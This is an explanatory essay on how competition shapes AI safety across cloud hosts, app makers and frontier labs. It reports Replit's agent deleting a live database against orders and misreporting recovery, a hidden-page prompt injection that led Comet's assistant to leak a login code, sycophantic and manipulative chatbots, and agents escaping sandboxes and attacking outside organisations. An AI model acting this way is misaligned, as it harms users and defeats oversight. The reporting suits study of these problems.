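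For now, cloud companies are under pressure to build faster because customers are waiting. If demand weakened, they would instead need to find users for the clusters they already have. That would give them a strong reason to promote heavy use, add popular models immediately and avoid turning customers away.

### Can the companies that supply the race also slow it?

Cloud companies supply computing power to nearly all the main AI labs and own parts of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their money and data centres let labs train larger models sooner than the labs' own revenue would allow. A cloud company earns money from training runs whichever lab comes out ahead, so it loses income if the labs agree to slow down.

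The same position gives Microsoft leverage over AI labs. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft was refusing to rent bare chips to new labs because it needed the capacity for existing business customers and its own products. The reason was commercial, but a company that can turn away a lab because chips are scarce could also turn away one that does no safety testing. The lab might then go to Oracle or a smaller provider, so a refusal would mainly delay it unless several suppliers applied the same rule.

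Cloud companies also lose little money by refusing customers at the moment. When the cluster in the example is full and other customers are waiting, its owner loses almost nothing by rejecting one of them. When it is half empty, rejecting a customer who would use a tenth of it costs the owner $360 million a year. Cloud companies can therefore best afford strict safety conditions during a shortage, and they would be wise to write those conditions into contracts before it ends.

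### How carefully did they check DeepSeek R1?

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. According to Xinhua's *Microsoft brings DeepSeek to its cloud* (2025), Microsoft announced on 29 January that R1 was available on Azure. Amazon offered it the next day. BGR's *Microsoft Just Added DeepSeek R1 To Azure AI Foundry And GitHub* reported that Microsoft did this even though OpenAI, its closest partner, claimed DeepSeek had used OpenAI's data without permission. Microsoft put offering a model in high demand ahead of protecting OpenAI.

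In its announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft said the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming", or deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, as well as automated assessments and extensive security reviews, but gave no results. Microsoft turned on its content filters by default and let customers opt out. It presented speed as a key advantage and told developers they could get access in less than a minute.

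Nine days is enough for automated tests but not for much slow work by experts. CAISI, the US government's testing office, later found that DeepSeek models including R1 would answer most openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak. Microsoft either missed this weakness in its checks or judged it acceptable with the filters on. The government testers ran the models without those filters, which may well have stopped many such requests. A customer who opted out of the filters would have lost that protection.

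Microsoft hosted the second release just as quickly. DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025, and the new version was on Azure by 6 June. Moneypenny (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, reported fourfold growth in deployments compared with the original in under 36 hours. A host that had waited another month for deeper testing would have missed that demand.

Anyone could download R1's weights, so the model would have remained available even if cloud companies had refused to host it. For an ordinary business, using it through Azure was probably safer than using DeepSeek's own app, because Microsoft added filters and the customer's data didn't have to go to DeepSeek. An outright ban on hosting would push some users towards services with fewer protections, so it is more useful to ask how much a host should require before it lists a model.

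### What do hosts promise to check?

The cloud companies' formal safety promises are strongest for models they make themselves. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025, Amazon promised not to deploy models it had developed that exceeded certain danger thresholds unless it had suitable safeguards. The thresholds cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The promise doesn't cover models that Amazon only hosts, such as R1. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, also focuses on its own most capable models. For other models, customers depend mainly on the host's filters, its terms of use and whatever testing it chooses to do.

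Catalogues have also grown too large for hosts to inspect every model closely. Microsoft added more than 9,000 models to Foundry in about a year and a half. If one tester had spent a week on each, the company would have needed roughly 130 full-time testers. Many of those models are probably small or near-copies of others, so a sensible host would closely examine only the most capable few. It could ask the developers of the rest for their test results and a description of their training data, and decline to list models without them. A small developer that wants to reach Microsoft's customers would have a good reason to comply.

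Testing models one at a time can still miss what they can do together. Suleyman describes a Microsoft security system in which a small model handles up to 90% of tasks and passes the hardest to GPT-5.4. He says the combination beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on a benchmark of cyber skills, at half the cost. A customer could assemble a similar system from models in a catalogue, and no one could tell how capable the system was from either model's test results.

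Interchangeable models do make it easier to withdraw a dangerous one. Suleyman advises businesses to assume that any model they depend on could vanish after a security incident, and to build products that can run on another. If customers follow that advice, a host can withdraw a model within hours without breaking their products. The host would have to choose the replacement carefully, because a model that matches the old one on cost and quality may have weaker safeguards.

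## What do companies that build on other firms' models race on?

Many application companies, whose products run mainly on other firms' models, already build the way Suleyman recommends. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, lets programmers choose among models from several labs. A rival editor can offer the same models just as soon, so the model alone can't set Cursor apart for long. Big Technology argues that the product built around the model may turn out to be the valuable part, though people in the industry used to dismiss such products as "wrappers" that the next model would make obsolete.

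### What is left to compete on?

Shipping quickly matters because rivals all get a new model at about the same time. The first code editor to support it well attracts programmers who want to try it, and some of them stay out of habit. A programmer who has spent months adjusting shortcuts and writing instructions for an assistant loses that work by leaving. Replit builds an app from a customer's description and also hosts the app and its database, so a customer who leaves may have to move a running business.

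Keeping customers can be worth more than getting a cheaper model. Suppose a coding assistant charges $20 a month and spends $8 of that on the model. If a tenth of its customers leave each month, the average customer stays for ten months and brings in $120 after model costs. Halving the price of the model raises that to $160, while halving the share of customers who leave raises it to $240.

Use also produces data that rivals can't get by renting the same model. Each time a programmer accepts, edits or deletes a suggestion, the company gets a little evidence of what good help looks like, and with enough of it the company can train its own model. Cursor no longer relies only on other firms' models. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX said in June 2026 that it and Cursor had spent months jointly training one.

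Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web and summarising the results, has put much of its effort into distribution. In July 2025 the Indian telecoms company Airtel began offering its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid service, and that October Perplexity made its Comet browser free. People open a browser before they decide where to ask a question, so a company that owns the browser can more easily make its own service their habit. It can also see some of what they do on other sites.

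However, a browser assistant can do more damage than a search page. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet's assistant fetch a login code from a user's email and post it publicly. An ordinary chatbot fooled by the same page would only have given a bad answer. Companies that race to let assistants act inside people's accounts take on a new kind of security risk, and users comparing browsers are unlikely to notice which company has dealt with it.

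Application companies also compete with their own suppliers. Big Technology notes that Anthropic once mainly sold API access but now earns a good deal from its own products, including the coding tool Claude Code. Suppliers have a cost advantage. If a lab keeps a 60% margin on inference, tokens for which Cursor pays $10 cost the lab's own coding tool $4.

### What happened when OpenAI tried to drop Cursor?

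Cursor had $2 billion in annualised revenue by the time it announced a partnership with SpaceX in the spring of 2026. The investor Tunguz explained the deal by dividing the coding business into computing, models and distribution. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have all three, while Cursor had only distribution. Kay reports in *Cursor Is Developing an AI Agent to Compete With Claude Cowork* that Cursor began leasing computing from SpaceX in April and then started work on a general-purpose agent to compete with Anthropic's product. In June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

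That price supports the view that wrappers are valuable. But the maker of the most successful independent coding tool still sold itself to a company with chips and models, which suggests that it did not feel safe relying on distribution alone.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed a cutoff on 12 November, the longest notice its contract allowed, and said Cursor would receive no future models. It wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI also said it had a new level of accountability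 for how customers used Astra, its forthcoming model.

IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the withdrawal as a commercial move that made access to models a way to compete. OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, so both explanations may be true. A lab with real concerns about a customer's conduct would also find it easier to act on them if the customer were a rival.

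On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off, and set no new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

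OpenAI credited the reversal to technical progress by the two teams and stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, and that SpaceX wanted to keep a popular supplier in a product it had just paid $60 billion for.

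If models were fully interchangeable, the threat would have meant little, because Cursor could have sent every request to another lab. But Cursor depended on OpenAI for models its users wanted, and SpaceX evidently thought those models were worth keeping. OpenAI's leverage was also limited, since programmers could have kept using its existing models in Cursor by entering their own API keys. OpenAI also had reason not to lose a tool that developers use every day.

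A supplier that can withdraw its model can also insist that the companies using it behave safely. But OpenAI has not explained the new protections in any detail, so outsiders can't tell whether they mainly stop SpaceX from distilling OpenAI's models or also help prevent people from misusing Astra. Sudden withdrawals are also risky, because an application company with 76 days to replace a model, as Cursor had, will be tempted to first retest whatever customers would notice soonest.

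### How can user ratings produce a flatterer?

Consumer chatbots also compete for return visits, and letting user approval influence their training can make them sycophantic, meaning that they flatter people and agree with them too readily. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. The updated chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

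OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April update made ChatGPT more flattering. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them using several reward signals, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

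Suppose a user wants to put all his savings into a doubtful business. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The candid answer wins 7.4 to 6.6 if the main signal counts for 80%, but the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6.5 if the two signals count equally. Training repeats such comparisons many times, so a moderate change in this weighting can alter how a chatbot behaves with everyone.

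OpenAI's checks before release missed the update's sycophancy because several of them also measured whether people liked the answers. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI required before deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to withdraw the update on Monday.

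OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements of how much each change contributed. The explanation is still good evidence because the company admitted overruling its own testers. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good.

The quick withdrawal is only partly reassuring, because this flattery was blatant enough for people to notice within days. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for less obvious flattery and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided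 with the writer in 51% of these cases.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. After eight exchanges, people who had used the flattering one were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the team's experiments, participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. The chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to how people judged their own conduct, so a company can't fix the problem by making its chatbot sound less friendly.

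These experiments measured what people said they would do, and a flattered user might still stop using the chatbot later. The participants were all Americans. The critical chatbot disapproved of their actions instead of staying neutral, which probably widened the difference. But a company running short user tests would see much the same reactions and conclude that the flattering model was better.

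An application company can end up with a more flattering model without training one. It can send some users to one model and some to another, then keep the one that more users return to. The easier it is to switch models, the more often the company can repeat the test. A routing system that chose models by their ratings would therefore drift towards flattery even if nobody at the company wanted that.

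### Why are companion chatbots hard to leave?

People use companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Character.AI lets users talk to characters that other users have created. It began by training its own models, but said in 2024 that it would rely more on other companies' models. Meta offers chatbots with personalities inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These run on Meta's own models, but Meta earns money from people's attention much as a companion app does.

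Cheaper models strengthen this incentive. Suppose an hour of conversation uses 200,000 tokens and brings in 5 cents from advertising. At $1 per million tokens, the model costs 20 cents and the company loses money whenever someone stays longer. At 10 cents per million, the model costs 2 cents and every extra hour is profitable. A fall in model prices can therefore give a company that would have limited conversations a reason to prolong them.

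*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure 37.4% of the time on average: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

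The clingy replies may not be deliberate, since models learn from fiction full of dramatic partings and many of the characters on these apps are supposed to be dramatic. But the range from 0% to 59% suggests that companies can control how often such replies occur. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so it also had less to gain from keeping people online.

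De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then varied how the companion answered the goodbye. The last column below covers only a sample of people who wrote back.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Further messages | Reacted negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | – |
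| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 4.1% |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 32.6% |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 10.9% |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 6.4% |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 20.8% |

People stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" reply and answered the others out of anger, not because they were enjoying themselves. Three-quarters of those in the sample who wrote back repeated that they wanted to leave, and many answered politely, as they would with a person.

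In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app or criticise it to others. Coercive and needy messages had the largest effect. Competition should therefore discourage such messages, but it may do little to discourage the curiosity hook, which kept people on the app longest and annoyed them least.

The experiment lasted minutes, and participants had only just met the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that appeals for care will work better on people already attached to a companion, because they have more to lose if it seems distressed. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people with long-term companions described constant requests for reassurance. One woman's companion suggested that her parents might not understand how much a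 concert meant to her.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance, quotes one user who gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another who had a panic attack when they found the site down. These accounts help explain how dependence develops but can't show how common it is.

### What have courts and governments done about it?

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that the company's chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship and failed to respond properly when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Other families filed similar lawsuits. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired the startup's founders, agreed to settle several of the lawsuits, so no jury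 decided in those cases whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

Character.AI imposed its age limit more than a year after the first of these suits, when young users could still switch to competing apps. A careful company can lose customers this way without making them safer, which is an argument for rules that apply to every app.

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta had permitted these conversations in writing, so the failure can't have been only a matter of too little testing.

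The following month the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. The seven included Meta, Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI. The FTC also asked how they make money from engagement, a useful question because their public safety policies may not include what product teams try to maximise. The inquiry gathers information and doesn't by itself punish anyone.

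China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 required companies to offer an easy way to leave, to let users stop without obstruction, and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A regulator could check compliance with a test much like the one De Freitas and colleagues ran. The curiosity hook would be harder to police, since a rule against obstruction may not cover a chatbot that only mentions that it has something else to say.

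### When do customers push for safety instead?

Companies have a better reason to be careful with business software, as Replit discovered in July 2025. Its coding agent deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the agent wrongly reported that he could not restore them. Lemkin described the incident publicly, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. Within days Replit was separating customers' test databases from their live ones, so that an agent's experiments could not destroy real records.

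That separation is an ordinary precaution in software development, and Replit should have had it before giving an agent access to customers' data. A company racing to ship new features is likely to postpone such work. But the damage was easier to notice than the harm from flattery, since a flattered user may never realise that anything went wrong. Once Lemkin saw the damage, he knew whom to blame, and other customers could ask Replit what it had changed.

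What these companies race on also depends on who pays. An employer that pays for a coding assistant gains nothing when its programmers spend longer talking to it, and loses money if the assistant leaks code or breaks a payment system. The employer can ask for access logs, limits on what agents may delete, and a contract that assigns responsibility for failures. Large buyers often have security staff to check the vendor's answers, at least for risks to their own business. With a companion app, the person who pays is usually the one who enjoys the flattery. If the app makes its money from advertising, the customers are advertisers, who also benefit when people stay longer.

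Like a cloud host, an application company with access to several models can drop one that turns out to be unsafe. But Cheng and colleagues found flattery in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other companies, so a company that switched suppliers without testing for flattery could easily end up with the same problem.

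## How does the short commercial life of a model press frontier labs to release?

When an application company moves its users to a newer model, the lab that trained the old one loses income from a model it has already paid to train. A lab that expects this soon will want to start selling each new model as early as possible. Safety testing is one of the last steps before a finished model reaches its first customers, so it is an obvious place to save time.

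### How does a model lose its value?

A lab loses the customers who will pay extra for the best model when a rival releases a better one. If an equally good model sells for less, customers have no reason to pay extra. Open models catch up in about four months, as measured by Epoch AI's index, and any host can then sell them at close to cost. A lab can also make its own model obsolete by releasing a successor, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week. The lab usually keeps its customers in that case, but it has less time to earn back what the old model cost.

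Epoch AI also measured how long each model stayed at the top of its index. GPT-4 led for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, took the lead, and their median stay was about seven weeks. The table gives the six longest leads. Its last column is inferred from release dates.

| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top | Overtaken by |
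|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

In three of these six cases, OpenAI replaced its own leading model with a newer one. It held the lead for 194 days with o1-mini and o1, and for about 161 days in 2025 with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A lab can therefore stay ahead for much longer than any one of its models, but only if it keeps releasing new ones.

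Epoch AI counts even the smallest increase in the top score as a change of leader. In its data, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, a gap far too small to show which model is better. Counting only clear differences would lengthen several leads. Losing the top spot also doesn't end a model's commercial life. GPT-5 and its close variants remained OpenAI's main models for about two months after GPT-5 lost first place on the index.

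### Does each model earn back what it cost?

On the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested thinking of each model as a separate company that spends money on training and then has to earn it back. In his example, every model earns twice what it cost to train, yet the lab's losses grow because it is always paying for a much larger successor.

| Year | Earned from the previous model | Spent training the next one | Lab's result |
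|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $100 million | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |

Amodei called the numbers a cartoon and assumed that the cost of running the models would not change the conclusion. When the host, John Collison, suggested that a model pays for itself in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to confirm any figure and said only that the business looks very viable when each model is considered separately.

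He also compared training models to developing drugs, which helps explain the pressure on testing. A drug's patent runs out on a fixed date, so clinical trials use up part of the time in which its maker can charge a high price. American law lets drugmakers extend some patents by up to five years to compensate. AI labs get no similar extension of their lead for time spent on careful testing.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tests the claim that each model pays for itself by estimating what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion, and the computing needed to answer requests cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before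 launch, so GPT-5 probably did not earn back its cost. At that rate of gross profit, recovering the $5 billion would have taken ten months, but GPT-5 was the main model for only four.

The estimate is rough because some of that $5 billion also paid for knowledge that OpenAI used in later models, and the $6 billion covers everything OpenAI sold at the time, including older models. Anthropic's finances, at least, have also improved greatly since then, as its accounts for the first half of 2026 show. Sevilla and colleagues expect that models may earn money for longer in future, because business customers sign longer deals and labs are finding their own niches. A model that kept learning from a customer's work would also be harder to replace.

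Labs depend on investors until they make a profit, and Fortune (2026) pointed out in February that investors' risk grows the longer they have to wait. Anthropic had just announced that its annualised revenue had grown tenfold in each of the past three years. If a company growing that fast fell a month behind schedule, its revenue at any given date would be about 17% lower.

### What does a month of extra testing cost?

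Suppose a lab's new model earns $300 million more per month before a rival overtakes it than after, and the lab cannot change the rival's launch date. The lab is deciding whether to spend another month on testing.

| | Rival arrives in six months | Rival arrives in two months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings if the lab launches now | $1.8 billion | $600 million |
| Extra earnings after a month's delay | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
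| Share lost | One sixth | Half |
| Rise in monthly earnings that would pay for the delay | 20% | 100% |

A month's delay for testing costs the lab $300 million whether the model sells for six months or two. A very rich lab that had already written off its training costs would therefore have the same reason to test in both cases. But most labs need the money to pay for the next model. If this one cost $500 million to train, the delay cuts the lab's profit from $1.3 billion to $1 billion in the six-month case and turns a $100 million profit into a $200 million loss in the two-month case.

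The last row matters because testing can also improve a product. With six months to sell a model, a one-month delay would break even if it made the model reliable enough to earn 20% more per month. With only two months, the model would have to earn twice as much per month.

Labs rarely know when a rival will launch. If the rival is equally likely to launch at any moment, and the average wait is T months, a delay of d months costs a lab 1 – e^(–d/T) of the expected extra earnings. A one-month delay costs 15% of them when the average wait is six months and 39% when it is two. Uncertainty about the rival's launch date slightly reduces the pressure to release but doesn't remove it.

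A delay costs the lab much less if the rival can start work only after the lab releases its model. A company that copies a model through distillation, for example, can't begin until it can send that model questions. If it then always needs two months, the lab can test for another month and still have two months of high earnings. The lab receives the same $600 million a month later, which costs it about $10 million if it could otherwise earn 20% a year on its money. A delay also costs little when the lab's own successor model will end the high earnings, because the lab can postpone both launches. In practice, some rivals are waiting to copy the lab's model and others will launch regardless, so the cost of a delay lies between those two cases.

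The pressure to release also depends on how quickly customers leave. A lab whose customers have signed yearly contracts loses little when a rival moves ahead for a few weeks. But if new customers tend to stay with the first model they try, launching a month late can cost a lab more than a month's earnings.

With a median lead of seven weeks, a new model takes first place about seven times a year. A single delay is easier to survive in this market than in a race for a decisive prize, because a lab that misses first place can try again within weeks, while the loser of a decisive race may never get a second chance. But the lab faces the same pressure to release at every launch, and a faster market doesn't shorten the time it takes to discover a dangerous ability. A lab that released a new model every two months and tested each for six months would have three models under test at once.

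### Have labs cut their testing short?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed the report. People involved described less thorough tests and too few resources, and said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

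According to a source cited by Windows Central, GPT-4's testers discovered dangerous capabilities two months into their work. Testers with only days would have missed them, although people who already know what to look for may find the same capabilities much sooner in the next model. Windows Central also mentions a 2024 report that OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had tested the model.

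These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, but METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, made a similar complaint publicly. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it evaluated OpenAI's new models "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so its results probably understate what the models could do. It also warned that testing before release isn't enough on its own, even when testers have plenty of time.

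Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, show mathematically how weaker tests delay a warning. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity and treat a test result as a lower bound, since testers can only report the most severe ability they have demonstrated. If a model is a distance d beyond a danger threshold, and testers detect abilities in that range at rate r, the chance that they notice it has crossed the threshold is 1 – e^(–rd).

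With r and d both equal to 1, testers have a 63% chance of noticing. If competition halves r, the chance falls to 39%, and the AI model has to be twice as far past the threshold to bring it back to 63%. Bova and colleagues list competition between labs and uncertainty about the pace of progress among the causes of such delays. Their model is theoretical and doesn't establish how much r falls when a lab cuts testing from months to days. At a lab with good automated tests, r might fall only slightly, at least for dangers the lab already understands.

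Labs have also released models without first publishing a safety report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and known risks, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. Google said it had tested Gemini before launch, and the model card's lateness doesn't prove otherwise. But three weeks is almost half of a typical seven-week lead, so a lab may already have earned much of what it hoped to before outside experts can criticise its tests.

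### What do the labs' own rules say about rivals?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a High level of dangerous capability before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. But OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

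The argument for the clause is that one careful lab can do little once an equally dangerous model is on sale elsewhere. If it holds back its own model, customers may go to the careless lab. OpenAI also set conditions for any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other lab's.

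These conditions still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition, possibly within weeks and while losing customers. If every lab adopted such a clause, the least careful one would lower the standard for all of them.

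It is unclear how long the clause will last. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No finished replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense because a pause by the lab in second place mainly helps the lab in first. But when the top two models are 0.29 points apart on Epoch AI's index, neither lab has a significant lead, so a rule that requires only a clear leader to pause has no effect just when the pressure to hurry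 is greatest.

### What made the pauses of 2026 affordable?

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work within months. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, also suspended some of its riskier training that month.

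On 20 September a research model in training at OpenAI used a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), which summarised the company's account. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

OpenAI still had new models to sell after it stopped training. It released its cheaper GPT-6 models two days after the September incident and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, probably while the pause was still in force. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, according to OpenAI's newsroom page. Nolan suggests that the labs' future may depend more on winning everyday business customers than on offering the most powerful model. If that is right, a lab can hold back its most powerful model and still compete for most of the money.

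GPT-6.1 Astra would also have replaced OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra, which had only gone on sale in September. By waiting, OpenAI gave up the extra income from a better model but kept selling the old one. Such a delay costs more the longer it lasts, because rivals keep improving. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. If OpenAI had launched the model at the start of October, it would have been selling it for almost seven weeks by then, about as long as a typical lead.

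Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was also slowing down. Its pause in August and its public support for slower frontier development made it less likely that a competitor would use OpenAI's delay to pull far ahead. When several labs postpone their launches together, each still has about as long to earn money from its model.

The training pauses were short and followed serious failures. Eleven days is less than a quarter of a seven-week lead. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so carrying on as before would also have risked lawsuits, new laws and the loss of nervous customers. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a warning sign alone would make a lab delay a profitable model.

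The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because press reports linked it to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. But few businesses would want an agent that ignores its limits, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. A lab's decision to hold back a model that customers would have liked but that posed a danger to other people would be stronger evidence.

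Google may have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro mostly for commercial reasons rather than safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, about six points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. A successor that didn't close that gap would have been hard to sell at a high price, so Google may have preferred to work on Gemini 4. A model can lose its commercial value before anyone outside the lab has used it. Google could also forgo the income more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic because it has other businesses.

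OpenAI has since adopted lasting safety requirements, which it acknowledges slow its releases. It now requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe, and a review before the model can move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. It trains frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways a model could escape. It has also built a system called Control Room, which IT之家 says can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that works, OpenAI may be able to stop one misbehaving model next time without halting the others for days.

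The new monitoring alone adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. If the same overhead had applied to all the computing that served GPT-5's users, it would have cost OpenAI about $800 million over four months, or 40% of the gross profit that Sevilla and colleagues estimated. OpenAI will have to pay for this monitoring for as long as it runs the models, while competing with companies that may spend much less on it.

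## Which rules do firms that expect commoditization lobby against?

OpenAI will have to pay for its new monitoring while some rivals spend little on theirs, and a law could make those rivals spend more. But a company that publishes its weights could not obey some safety laws, such as a requirement to shut down every copy of a model, because it cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Much of the lobbying over AI since 2024 has therefore been about whether a law should hold the company that trains a model responsible or the company that deploys it.

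### Why do rules on models weigh more on open developers?

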